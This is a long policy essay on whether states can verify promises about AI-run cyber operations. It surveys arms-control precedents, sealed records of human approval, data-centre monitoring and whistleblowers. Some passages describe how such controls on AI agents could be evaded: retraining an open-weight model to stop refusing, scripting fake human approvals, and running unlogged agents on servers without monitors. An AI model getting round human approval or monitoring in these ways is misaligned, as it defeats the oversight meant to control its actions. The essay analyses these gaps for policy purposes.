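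This worked because missiles are large, easy to count and hard to build in secret. A satellite photograph of one outside the declared sites would by itself be evidence of cheating. But an AI agent is a set of files, which a ministry can copy a thousand times in an afternoon, run from rented servers abroad and delete when the job is done. Inspectors who visited the ministry's declared offices would learn nothing about operations run from elsewhere. Any agent they found there would not be obviously forbidden, because the same agent that breaks into foreign banks may also test the ministry's own defences.

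*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to contrast missile silos with biological weapons. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and an inspector who checks it may learn a company's trade secrets. This is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system. Tools for breaking into computers are much more like fermenters than silos.

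Negotiators may also disagree about how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet leader Khrushchev offered three. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Negotiators of a cyber restraint would have to make the same kind of judgement with much poorer instruments.

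Even a working inspection system can collapse for political reasons. Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. By then governments had abandoned three other arms treaties, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

### Why monitoring can expose secrets

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that an arms agreement is workable only if monitoring is good enough to catch a cheating state with high probability, but does not reveal so much about a state that its rival gains a military advantage. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states keep arming, even though an agreement would leave both better off.

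Iraq obstructed weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because, according to Coe and Vaynman, it thought the United States would use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured the rest of the world. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed weaknesses in its forces. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which rivals could count through ordinary spying. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

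Coe and Vaynman's model makes the first requirement precise. A state that arms in secret pays a cost k and has a chance λ (lambda) of succeeding within a given period. If it fails, its rival still has a chance τ (tau) of detecting the attempt. The state keeps its promise if the expected loss from punishment is at least as large as the expected gain from cheating. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, the condition is

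(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k.

S is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, and G is how much better off the state would be after arming successfully than after getting caught. Suppose, with invented figures, that λ is 10%, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. The right-hand side is then 8, so the chance of punishment must be at least 8 divided by 20, or 40%. Because 10% of attempts would succeed and thereby reveal the cheating, the rival needs to detect only a third of the failed attempts.

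This calculation assumes that everyone finds out as soon as a state succeeds in arming. That is reasonable for a nuclear test or a new fleet, but a ministry can hold a zero-day or run autonomous agents for years without anyone else knowing. If success stays hidden, the rival has to detect 40% of all attempts.

For exploits, the second requirement is even harder to meet. Suppose a state tries to show that it is withholding only five zero-days by letting inspectors see all five. The inspectors' government could protect its own computers within days and use the same flaws to attack the state that revealed them. Even if the inspectors learned only that three of the flaws were in a certain brand of firewall, their government could replace its firewalls of that brand. Showing all five flaws also would not prove that the state had no sixth.

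Records of human approval stay useful for longer, but they are still sensitive. An old approval might name a victim whose network the state is still reading, or show which officers choose the targets. Checking a promise not to attack AI infrastructure exposes the least, because a victim can report an outage without help from the accused state. In this respect the promise resembles the limits on warships, at least for attacks that cause visible damage.

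Better technology may not make monitoring more acceptable. Daley points out that AI can draw revealing conclusions from harmless-looking data, and that a rival's future systems might draw them from data a state has already handed over. A state that fears this will hand over less, which leaves its rival less certain and gives it a reason to demand more. As a partial remedy, Daley suggests letting the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on.

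### How much proof would another state want?

In their 2015 report, the UN's governmental experts wrote that accusations of wrongful acts by states "should be substantiated". They added that an attack's apparent origin in a country may not be enough to blame its government. They did not say how strong the evidence had to be or who should see it. *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations* (Shany and Schmitt, 2020) reports that the United States and Britain deny any legal duty to publish evidence when they accuse another state. Shany and Schmitt also found no threshold of proof in the EU's rules for cyber sanctions.

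The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, has set a high standard of proof. In 1946, mines damaged two British warships in Albanian waters. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the judges let Britain rely on indirect evidence because Albania had exclusive control of the area, but only if the inferences drawn from it left "no room for reasonable doubt". They found that Albania must have known about the mines, but did not accept Britain's claim that Yugoslavia had laid them.

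In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the United States argued that Iran had laid a mine that hit an American warship in 1988. Other mines in the same area had serial numbers matching those of Iranian mines. The judges called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Investigators who match an intruder's malware to a state's earlier tools have similar evidence, though malware is much easier to copy than a mine.

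The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, as it said in its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Few cyber intrusions would be that serious, so a state alleging one might need somewhat less conclusive evidence.

If a state works through contractors, an accuser also has to show that the state controlled them. In the *Nicaragua* case (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had funded, trained and equipped the Contra rebels, but that it would be responsible for their acts only if it had effective control of the particular operations. A ministry that hires a hacking company could try the same defence.

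Most accusations never reach the Court, because it can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. A government can act on weaker evidence than the Court requires when deciding whether to protest, impose sanctions or leave an agreement. A government that put the probability of a breach at 90% might well impose sanctions, while judges who required proof beyond reasonable doubt would probably dismiss the case.

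In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain refused to hand over its naval orders, citing secrecy, and the judges drew no conclusion from the refusal. A state that refused to open its approval records might escape blame in the same way. Negotiators could prevent this by making the refusal itself a breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) raises this option for rules on large AI systems.

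### An independent attribution body

In *Stateless Attribution*, a RAND study sponsored by Microsoft, Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017) proposed a permanent body of 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research organisations. They would give governments no seats, arguing that governments keep their evidence secret, make accusations for political reasons and would steer the body away from their own operations.

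An investigation would begin only if the victim asked for one and gave the investigators access to its data. The body would choose which requests to accept, and a team, usually of fewer than ten people, would examine the technical evidence. Team members would analyse it independently before trying to agree. After giving the parties time to respond, the body would publish its finding and evidence, with a level of confidence and any dissenting opinions, but it would leave punishment to others.

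Such a body could help most with attacks on AI infrastructure, because the owner of a disabled data centre would have good reason to ask for an investigation. Its experts could rarely tell whether a person had supervised an intrusion unless an AI developer shared its telemetry. An unexploited software flaw would have no victim to request an investigation.

The experts would also lack government intelligence. Davis and colleagues accept that, without it, the experts would in some cases have to declare that they could not reach a finding. The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures shows how much difference such intelligence can make. The FBI blamed North Korea but withheld some of its evidence to protect its sources. A group of companies led by the security firm Novetta later published technical evidence linking the attack to the Lazarus hacking group, but did not accuse North Korea. Under an agreement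 that binds only states, evidence against a hacking group would not be enough to establish a breach.

National loyalties might be hard to keep out of the body. Davis and colleagues list Kaspersky, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Huawei among its possible members, and hope this mix would stop any government from shaping the findings through a friendly company. But if Russian and Chinese experts dissented from every finding against their governments, and American experts did the same, readers would again have to choose which country to believe.

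Independent investigators have succeeded outside cyber operations. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, a Dutch-led team published evidence pointing to Russian units. Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, made the findings more precise. Russia denied responsibility, but Davis and colleagues describe a general consensus that the findings were credible. Bellingcat relied on public evidence, which is rare after a cyber intrusion.

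Others have proposed different designs. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggested a council of states in 2014, and Microsoft suggested a joint public and private organisation in 2016. Droz and Stauffacher (2018), in *Trust and Attribution in Cyberspace*, proposed an independent network of organisations that would review attributions. According to Shany and Schmitt, only the CyberPeace Institute had got beyond the planning stage by 2020. It was founded in 2019 with support from Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation, and they describe it as a source of information that helps others attribute attacks.

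Shany and Schmitt held workshops with officials and other experts to consider whether an international attribution body would be feasible and useful. The discussions suggested that earlier proposals had stalled partly because some states with strong cyber forces saw no need for one. These states can investigate attacks themselves, and some fear that an outside body would reduce their freedom to decide whom to blame and how to respond. States with fewer resources were more interested, which fits Cuba's request at the UN in July 2026 for a multilateral way to establish where incidents come from.

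The body would not need the accused state's consent, because the victim would supply the data. But the states most able to run AI intrusions might never accept its findings. A joint study by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies describes differences between American and Chinese views of public attribution, including how to settle disputes. Opinio Juris' *International Cyber Law Strategy for the UN Global Mechanism* (2026) suggests that the UN forum could instead review whether each state's public record of cyber activity appears consistent with international law. It predicts that many, if not most, states would resist a mandatory review. Such a review would also miss covert operations, because they would not be in the public record.

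### A sealed record of human approval

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed checking, after each attack by an armed drone or other remotely operated weapon, that a person had approved it. They thought it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software had no autonomous mode, and an army could install one after inspectors left. Under their proposal, the state would record each attack, keep the record and deposit only its hash with a treaty organisation, so that nobody could alter the record unnoticed.

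Adapted to an AI-run intrusion, the scheme might work like this:

1. At 14:02 on 3 March, a ministry's agent pauses before breaking into a foreign shipping company. It shows an officer the target, the flaw it wants to exploit and the expected effect.
2. At 14:04 the officer inserts a personal key and approves. The console saves what was on the screen, the officer's command and a video of the officer's hands.
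3. A tamper-resistant device computes the hash of this record, adds the time and sends both to an outside body. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design would be public. The ministry keeps the record itself.
4. A second glass box, on the server running the agent, receives the hash and notes that the exploit ran at 14:05.
5. In July the company's government discovers the break-in and challenges the ministry. The ministry hands over the record, and the outside body computes the hash again.

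If the hashes match, nobody has altered the record since 3 March. If the devices' clocks were also right, the approval came before the exploit. In an update of the scheme, *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) suggests that the outside body could wait several months before asking for a record, so that an enemy could not use it in the same conflict. The body could choose records at random or in response to a suspicion.

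The record would not show that the officer had understood the request. To meet Gubrud and Altmann's demanding standard for understanding, a commander must be able to judge the target without relying on a machine's assessment, and must hold fire if the information is insufficient. For an intrusion, the officer might have to check the original scan results as well as the agent's summary, which would be practical only for a few important steps.

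A more serious limitation is that the outside body can't tell whether the ministry logged every operation, because the ministry could run other agents on servers without glass boxes. Random checks would never reveal these operations, since the outside body can choose only from the hashes it has received. A challenge based on a victim's evidence might reveal them. Suppose the ministry ran 100 intrusions and logged 90 of them, and victims challenged five of the 100 at random. The chance that at least one of the five was unlogged is about 42%. That chance would be much lower if the ministry used its stealthiest tools for the unlogged intrusions.

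Even then, the ministry could deny running the operation. Gubrud and Altmann's plan requires states to register every remotely operated weapon, and investigators can sometimes identify a drone from its wreckage. An AI agent leaves no wreckage and can run from any server. If the ministry produces no record, it may have broken its promise or had nothing to do with the intrusion. The challenger therefore has to attribute the operation to the ministry before treating a missing record as evidence of a violation.

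A ministry that followed the rules when it broke into a shipping company, for example, would have to admit the intrusion to prove that a person had approved it. Few intelligence services would do that just to show that they had supervised their software properly.

Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm that recordings are authentic, even before states agree on a treaty. If several states took part in the arrangement, the intermediary might also tell the victim of a cyber operation that a valid approval existed without saying which state gave it. The victim would still learn that one of the participating states was responsible. The intermediary's staff could read the records on the ministry's premises, as outside investigators did at OpenAI.

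The timing of deposits could also reveal which state carried out an operation. Gubrud and Altmann say that a stolen collection of hashes would contain only "strings of gibberish", but each hash would have a timestamp. If a victim's logs showed an exploit at 14:05 and a ministry had deposited a hash at 14:04, the victim would have good reason to suspect the ministry. The ministry could avoid this by combining each day's records and depositing a single hash at midnight, even on days without operations. Outsiders would then have to trust the glass box's clock to know that an operation was approved before it was carried out.

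The equipment would be cheap. According to Altmann, armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks, and hashing software is widely used. Altmann also says researchers still need to study systematically how states might cheat.

### Inspecting data centres and AI workloads

Some researchers have proposed monitoring the computers that run AI. Baker and colleagues say a verifier must confirm that a state's declared data centres are being used as the state claims, and that it has no undeclared ones. They describe six possible sources of assurance: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff.

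The verifier could check the declared data centres by rerunning a sample of their recorded work on a computer that both sides trust and comparing the results. Power readings would help show whether the records account for everything the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes finding undeclared computers mainly by tracking AI chips through the supply chain, because secret data centres may be hard to spot. Inspectors could begin with existing technology by counting the chips at known sites and installing cameras to make sure that none leave.

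These methods suit large AI projects much better than intrusions. Baker and colleagues limit their report to uses of thousands of chips over several months. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a single server with eight chips of 192 gigabytes, which has about 1.5 terabytes of memory. An agent running on that server for three days would use 24 chip-days, while training a model on 5,000 chips for 90 days uses 450,000, almost 19,000 times as much. At a site with 5,000 chips, a 1% error in the accounts would hide 50 chips, enough for six such servers.

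Scher and Thiergart recognise that inspectors may need to monitor fairly small sites, because a state could spread the training of one model across many of them. One of the methods they find most promising would limit how much data could enter or leave a group of, for example, 128 chips. The chips could still answer text prompts but could not efficiently join others in training a large model. This limit would not stop an AI agent from carrying out an intrusion, because the agent can do so using text prompts alone.

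Inspectors would have to read prompts to find intrusions, because an AI agent attacking a company uses a data centre in much the same way as one helping a programmer. Reading the prompts would expose the state's other intelligence work and the private business of the data centre's other users.

Scher and Thiergart also discuss training AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. For instance, a model could refuse to use an exploit until a person had approved it. They thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for 2024 systems. But a ministry with its own copy of an open-weight model could retrain it to stop refusing, or a script could supply the approval in place of a person.

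Data-centre verification might be more useful for checking a promise to disclose software flaws, because searching huge amounts of software could occupy many chips. A verifier could rerun part of a declared search and compare the flaws it found with those the state had reported. To get the same results, the verifier would have to reproduce the random choices the model made while generating its answers. It would also see the flaws, unless both sides trusted a computer to reveal only how many the state had left out. Scher and Thiergart describe chip features that let approved programs run without showing either side the other's secrets, but they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. The state could also run its most sensitive searches on undeclared machines.

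A verifier checking promises about AI infrastructure might recognise a stolen model if it could identify the models in a rival's data centre. A thief could make this harder by changing the weights slightly or keeping the model on a few undeclared servers. As Daley warns, inspections could also reveal where a country's computing bottlenecks are, which would be useful to a future attacker.

States could not introduce most of this monitoring soon. Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research, and Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the hardware methods until engineers make substantial progress.

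### Protected whistleblowers and contact points

Employees may know things that inspectors could not find in any computer, for example that a ministry kept a flaw secret or told its officers to skip the approval step. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built up a large secret weapons programme. The convention had no inspectors to find it. British officials learned a great deal about the programme in 1989, when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected.

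Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. If 50 people know, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is about 39%, compared with about 5% if only five people know. A ministry that automates its intrusions with AI agents needs fewer people to carry them out, which could make breaches easier to keep secret.

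Gubrud and Altmann propose national laws requiring soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. A similar law for cyber operations could let employees report a breach confidentially to a named office without giving it unrelated secrets. Rivals would have little confidence in an office run by the state itself. If the office were international, the state would fear that foreign spies might use it to recruit employees, and the employees might fear that their government was watching who contacted it.

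A whistleblower could also help with the main weakness of sealed approval records. If an employee reported that the ministry ran an unlogged operation on 9 May, the outside body could ask for that record. The employee might be mistaken or have a grudge, but investigators could compare the reported date and target with the victim's logs. Baker and colleagues also suggest interviewing staff and looking for inconsistencies, though people who have rehearsed a story can be hard to catch.

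Contact points would be the easiest of these measures to accept, because governments would choose what to reveal. The UN already has a directory of officials whom other governments can contact about cyber incidents. UNIDIR reports that the July plenary discussed the directory, and NAMIB reports that Russia wants to improve it.

A contact point could let a state that had lost control of an agent warn the victim before the victim retaliated. A victim could also use it to ask another government to preserve its approval records for a particular day. If that government later said it had routinely deleted them, the victim could show that the request had arrived first. But an official at a contact point may not know about a secret operation and could pass on a false denial.

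### Which proposal suits which restraint?

The ratings in this table are rough judgements of how much each proposal could help if states accepted it.

| Proposal | Keeping people in charge of intrusions | Disclosing flaws found by AI | Leaving AI infrastructure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attribution body | Little, because victims rarely have evidence of approvals | None for flaws that nobody has used | Considerable for visible damage, less for theft |
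| Sealed approval records | Considerable, but only for operations that the state logs and admits | Little, since a state need not log what it finds | Little, unless the state admits the operation |
| Data-centre verification | Very little, because an intrusion needs few chips | Some, for large searches that the state declares | Some, if a stolen model runs in a declared data centre |
| Protected whistleblowers | Considerable, if enough people know | Considerable, and perhaps the only source for unused flaws | Some, especially for thefts that the victim missed |
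| Contact points | Some, for reporting accidents and requesting records | Little, beyond passing on reports | Some, for warnings and urgent questions |

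## Can a rule that nobody can check still change behaviour?

A rule that outsiders cannot check can still change what a state does if people inside the state have their own reasons to follow it, but those reasons are not always enough. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The United States apparently complied with it, while the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

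### When breaking a rule pays

A sceptic would expect a state to break a rule whenever it gains more than it expects to lose. The expected loss is the chance that others catch the state and believe the evidence, multiplied by the harm the state would then suffer. Suppose a secret breach is worth 10 units to a state, and exposure would do it 40 units of harm through sanctions, retaliation and lost trust. The chance of exposure then has to be at least 25% to deter the state, because 25% of 40 is 10.

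Investigators must detect a breach and also convince other governments that it happened. If they detect 40% of breaches and convince other governments in 60% of those cases, the chance of exposure is 24%, and the state still gains slightly by cheating.

A breach can also cost something inside the government, whether or not any outsider hears of it. Lawyers may delay the operation, officers may object, and managers have to limit who knows about it in case somebody leaks. If these costs come to 6, the breach is worth only 4, and

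required chance of exposure = (gain − internal cost) ÷ loss = (10 − 6) ÷ 40 = 10%.

The state suffers the internal loss every time it breaks the rule, so a loss of 6 deters it as much as a 15-percentage-point increase in the chance of exposure would.

Internal costs have to provide nearly all the deterrence when outsiders can see almost nothing. If an agency finds a zero-day and never uses it, the chance of exposure may be close to zero, so the internal cost would have to be about 10 to stop the agency from withholding the flaw. A state that valued an AI model at 60 would steal it even if exposure were certain, because it would still gain 14 after subtracting both costs.

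The calculation also treats the state as a single decision-maker. In practice, an intelligence agency gets the stolen files, while exporters and diplomats suffer most of the consequences. If the agency counts only half the loss, exposure has to be twice as likely to deter it. The agency has to deal with legal reviews and staff objections itself, so these are harder for it to ignore.

### Cooperation despite false alarms

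States can sometimes cooperate even when their evidence about each other is unreliable. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) showed how this might work in a cartel, a group of companies that agree to produce less so that prices stay high. Each company can cheat by secretly producing more. The others see only the market price, which can fall either because one of them cheated or because customers bought less.

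In the model, whenever the price falls below a certain level, the companies raise production to what it would be without a cartel. They keep it there for a fixed period, then cut it again. The threat of such a price war deters every company from cheating, so the price wars that do break out are all due to weak demand. The companies still have to fight them, because cheating would be profitable if low prices didn't lead to a price war.

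Two states could treat reports of a breach in the same way. Suppose they retaliate against each other for two years after any alarm, each losing 40 in total, and a breach is again worth 10. The chance of an alarm is 10% in a year when both comply and 35% if one of them cheats. Cheating therefore raises the chance of retaliation by 25 percentage points, which is just enough to deter it. But two honest states would still have an alarm after ten years of cooperation on average, and would spend about one year in six retaliating when neither had cheated.

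The table compares this example with three others.

| Monitoring | Alarm if both comply | Alarm if one cheats | Loss needed to deter a gain of 10 | Cost of false alarms per year of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 35% | 40 | 4 |
| One monitor with more false alarms | 30% | 55% | 40 | 12 |
| Two independent monitors that must agree | 1% | 12% | 89 | 0.9 |
| A monitor that cannot detect cheating | 10% | 10% | No loss is enough | Not applicable |

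The second monitor deters cheating just as well as the first, but an honest state now loses 12 a year to false alarms and might prefer no agreement. Waiting for another monitor to confirm each alarm cuts this loss to less than 1. Most breaches would then go unconfirmed, so the states would have to threaten more than twice the punishment. They would also need monitors that make mistakes independently, but one planted clue might fool both.

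In the bottom row, retaliation has no deterrent value at all. A promise to disclose unused flaws comes close to this.

The companies in the cartel all see the same market price, but the victim of a cyber intrusion may have evidence that it cannot show to anyone else. Its retaliation may then look like an unprovoked attack, and the other state may retaliate in turn.

### How a rule can work from the inside

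*Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Finnemore and Hollis, 2016) uses a standard definition of a norm: "collective expectations for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". It describes how norms can be spread through incentives, persuasion and socialisation. Incentives work only if somebody can see whether a state complied, but persuasion does not depend on this. In socialisation, newcomers adopt the habits of a group they want to belong to. The people watching them are usually colleagues, who can see much that foreigners cannot.

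Laws and military orders are the most direct way to make a rule binding within a government. An officer who skips a required approval risks their career even if no foreigner learns of the operation. Interface estimates that an officer planning a US Air Force cyber operation within NATO would have to consult roughly 300 pages of doctrine. American officials have asked whether "lawyers can lose wars" by stifling cyber capabilities, which suggests that legal review holds some operations back. But a government can change its orders in secret, so they restrain junior officers more than the leaders who issue them.

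Professional habit can outlast the reasons for a rule. Finnemore and Hollis give the example of a week-long meeting where people sit anywhere on the first day and by the end think of those seats as their own. Similarly, officers trained to check an AI agent's target before approving an exploit may keep doing so after people stop asking about the treaty.

Habit can just as easily establish a rule that permits unrestrained operations. Finnemore and Hollis argue that the United States charged five Chinese officers in 2014 to stop commercial espionage from becoming acceptable through repetition. If states run autonomous intrusions for several years and nobody objects, those that later promise to supervise them will have to change an established practice.

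The design of a tool can make compliance the easiest option. An agent framework could pause before every exploit and require two officers' keys to continue. A ministry's engineers could remove the pause, but someone would have to order the change, and the engineers would know. Default settings also tend to persist. When Finnemore and Hollis wrote, network administrators still widely used an old protocol for managing devices, although more secure ones could do the same job.

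Officials may also worry that somebody will expose them years later, but this is a weak deterrent if they care less about distant losses than about immediate gains. Suppose a breach has a 50% chance of coming to light after 17 years, which is how long the Soviet Union and then Russia violated the Biological Weapons Convention before admitting it. If officials discount future losses by 5% a year, a loss of 40 in 17 years counts as about 17 today, and the 50% chance of exposure reduces that to less than 9. A breach that gains them 10 would still be tempting, especially to a minister who expects to retire within five years.

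Finally, even an insincere promise gives critics a standard to hold a government to. In the Helsinki Accords of 1975, the Soviet Union accepted human rights commitments it did not intend to keep. Activists used them to press for change, and founded Helsinki Watch, which later became Human Rights Watch. Finnemore and Hollis suggest that insincere promises can turn into real compliance this way. However, the victims of Soviet repression knew what was happening to them and could tell others. If a ministry secretly withholds a software flaw, its critics may have no evidence to cite.

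*Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (Finnemore, 2017) recommends appealing to states' desire for a good reputation, but a breach harms a state's reputation only if someone discovers it. The desire might even encourage a state to sign a promise and hide its breaches better.

### Do planners of cyber operations care about norms?

Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cyber policy, doubts that it can. In *When Do Cyber Campaigns Cross a Line?* (2025), he responded to a list of "red flags" from Interface, a German think tank. He wrote that the architects of cyber operations do not "really care about norms", and that Interface's preferred rules would not change what states do. He thinks governments care about political consequences and the risk of retaliation.

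Interface partly agrees. It writes in its paper that operators "rarely seek to fully align with normative standards" but carefully weigh political costs and possible retaliation. It hopes clearer thresholds will raise those costs by helping victims recognise irresponsible operations and respond firmly. The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether victims would respond.

Uren has good reasons to doubt that they would. During the 2016 American presidential election, some Americans benefited from foreign interference and did not want to admit it had happened. He thinks that disputes over tariffs, minerals and AI technology drowned out concerns about Volt Typhoon's access to American infrastructure. If such competing interests cut the expected loss in the earlier example from 40 to 15, the chance of exposure would have to rise from 25% to 67% to deter a breach.

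There is some evidence of restraint. Interface could not find any state cyber operation publicly and directly linked to physical injury or death, and Uren agrees that states have stayed below this threshold. But they may have done so out of moral conviction, fear of retaliation or lack of opportunity, and the absence of deaths doesn't show which. Some deaths caused by cyber operations may also have gone unrecognised, for example if a patient died after a hospital's computers failed.

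Uren was more hopeful about the red flag for losing control of an operation. States have released nothing as destructive since NotPetya, malware that spread uncontrollably around the world in 2017, and he suggested that at first glance they seemed to have learned from it. He expected policymakers to take this flag seriously because they do not want an overexcited contractor to start a crisis. Interface also applies the flag to AI, warning that operators who use AI-written code without reviewing it thoroughly may not understand how their malware behaves.

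The Hugging Face intrusion has since given policymakers another reason to worry about control. A planner who does not care about norms may still want a person to approve an agent's actions.

Finnemore and Hollis would not expect a published list to do much by itself. They write that "simply pronouncing" norms is unlikely to work, and that failure may even be the most common outcome. But they were too hopeful about at least one norm, the ban on commercial cyber espionage. In 2016 they thought it might be spreading rapidly, because it had gone from the United States and China to Britain and then the whole G20. Two years later the United States accused China of breaking it. Many governments can adopt a norm quickly without changing what their agencies do.

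### What the Biological Weapons Convention changed

Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons after giving up its own programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that Britain's draft included on-site verification, but that the United States and the Soviet Union removed it when they negotiated the final text. Governments signed the treaty in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

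The American case offers only limited support for the idea that uncheckable treaties change behaviour. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the United States had just made its programme work after 25 years, and it then destroyed its whole stockpile within three years. Nixon could do this partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. The convention cannot explain why the programme ended, though it may have made it harder for later presidents to restart it.

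The convention also did not stop other countries from starting programmes. The number of states with active programmes may have peaked at eight in 1990, fifteen years after the convention took effect, though not all of those states had joined it. It is not known how many states would have had programmes without the convention.

The Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, while diplomats were still preparing the convention. Leitenberg describes 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 biological agents and the means to deliver them. Some factories were ready to make thousands of tons within a year if war with the United States seemed likely.

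The Biological Weapons Convention affected how the Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) explains that officials classified the programme even more strictly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. Very few people received the special clearance, which made the programme harder to run but also left few people in a position to object.

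Soviet institutions offered little resistance in any case. According to Zilinskas, the Politburo, the country's highest decision-making body, left most military questions to the defence ministry. Once officials knew that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, favoured a policy, they carried it out without question. Some people in the ministry thought biological weapons were ineffective, or unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. But their objections were practical, and supporters of the programme could answer them by promising that genetic engineering would produce better weapons.

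Supporters probably also argued that Nixon had lied. Zilinskas thinks Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the programme, told colleagues that the United States had moved its weapons work to private companies and universities. Without inspections, his opponents would have had trouble proving him wrong.

American agencies had made the claim more believable. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence, and after November 1969 a double agent said the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. The White House found out in early 1971 and stopped the operation by mid-1971. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, says the deception may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief in a hidden American programme. Leitenberg later concluded from interviews with former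 Soviet officials and scientists that it had not affected the decision.

The Central Committee papers that historians have obtained never mention the operation, but they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. The false reports came early enough that they might have influenced it. However, the Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons since 1928 and had plenty of other reasons to continue.

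The Soviet biological weapons programme did not end quickly after Vladimir Pasechnik's defection exposed it in 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed. His denials show that the Biological Weapons Convention had some force, because he evidently did not think he could defend the weapons openly, but it did not make him close the programme. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, admitted the violation in 1992 and promised to end it, but kept the officials who had run the programme in their jobs.

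Outsiders still cannot establish whether all the work has stopped. Three Russian military laboratories remained closed to them when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

The history fits Uren's scepticism better than the hope that a treaty will gradually persuade everyone who signs it. The Soviet Union had been breaking the rule since the convention began. The rule mattered most where a government already wanted to follow it, and even there the rule's own effect is hard to measure.

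### Which AI restraints have support from inside?

Among rules that nobody can check, a promise to supervise AI intrusions probably has the best chance of changing behaviour. Commanders want their AI agents to attack the right target, and a required approval helps them prevent accidents and know whom to blame. They can put the requirement into orders, training and software without waiting for a treaty. Military doctrine still has gaps, though. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, for example, does not apply to cyber capabilities.

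This support would weaken when supervision made operations too slow. Suppose an agent could exploit a flaw in two minutes, but the victim would repair it in ten and an officer needed thirty to check the target. The commander would be tempted to approve a whole class of targets in advance. Officers might also begin to approve every request without reading it. A ministry that had automated most of its work would also have fewer employees to object.

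Support for disclosing software flaws is broad but uneven. Finnemore and Hollis point out that companies, researchers, users and governments favour it for different reasons. Companies want to protect their profits, some researchers want to be paid, and governments want to secure the software they use. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized": people accept a rule without agreeing on why.

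When an agency's AI finds a flaw in software that the country's own hospitals use, other officials have a strong reason to want it repaired. They have almost no reason to if the flaw is in a firewall that only a rival's army uses. An American agency that never submits a flaw for review avoids both foreign monitoring and objections from civilian departments.

A promise to leave AI infrastructure alone has the weakest support inside the state that makes it. It mainly benefits foreign laboratories and data centres, and spies who specialise in stealing secrets have no professional reason to spare AI companies.

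The best argument against an attack within a government is that it might make such attacks normal. Finnemore and Hollis think this fear partly explains why the United States would not discuss Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges and that press reports attribute to Washington. If so, the fear kept American officials quiet about the attack but did not prevent it. Countries with few data centres also have much less to lose from such a precedent than countries with many. States would have to rely mainly on detection from outside to uphold this restraint.

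### When an uncheckable promise does harm

The most obvious danger is that only scrupulous states will keep the promise. In the earlier example, a breach is worth 10 and exposure costs 40. If the chance of exposure is 15%, a state with an internal cost of 6 expects to lose 12 from a breach, so it complies, while a rival with no internal cost expects to lose only 6, so it cheats.

How much a rival's cheating hurts an honest state depends on what the honest state has given up. The United States lost little by renouncing biological weapons, because it had other weapons and did not think it needed biological ones. A state that discloses flaws in software it uses also gets some benefit, whatever its rivals do. It loses more if it stops spying on foreign AI laboratories while a rival continues to copy its models. Before agreeing to a rule it cannot check, a government should ask whether it would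 still want to comply if the other government lied.

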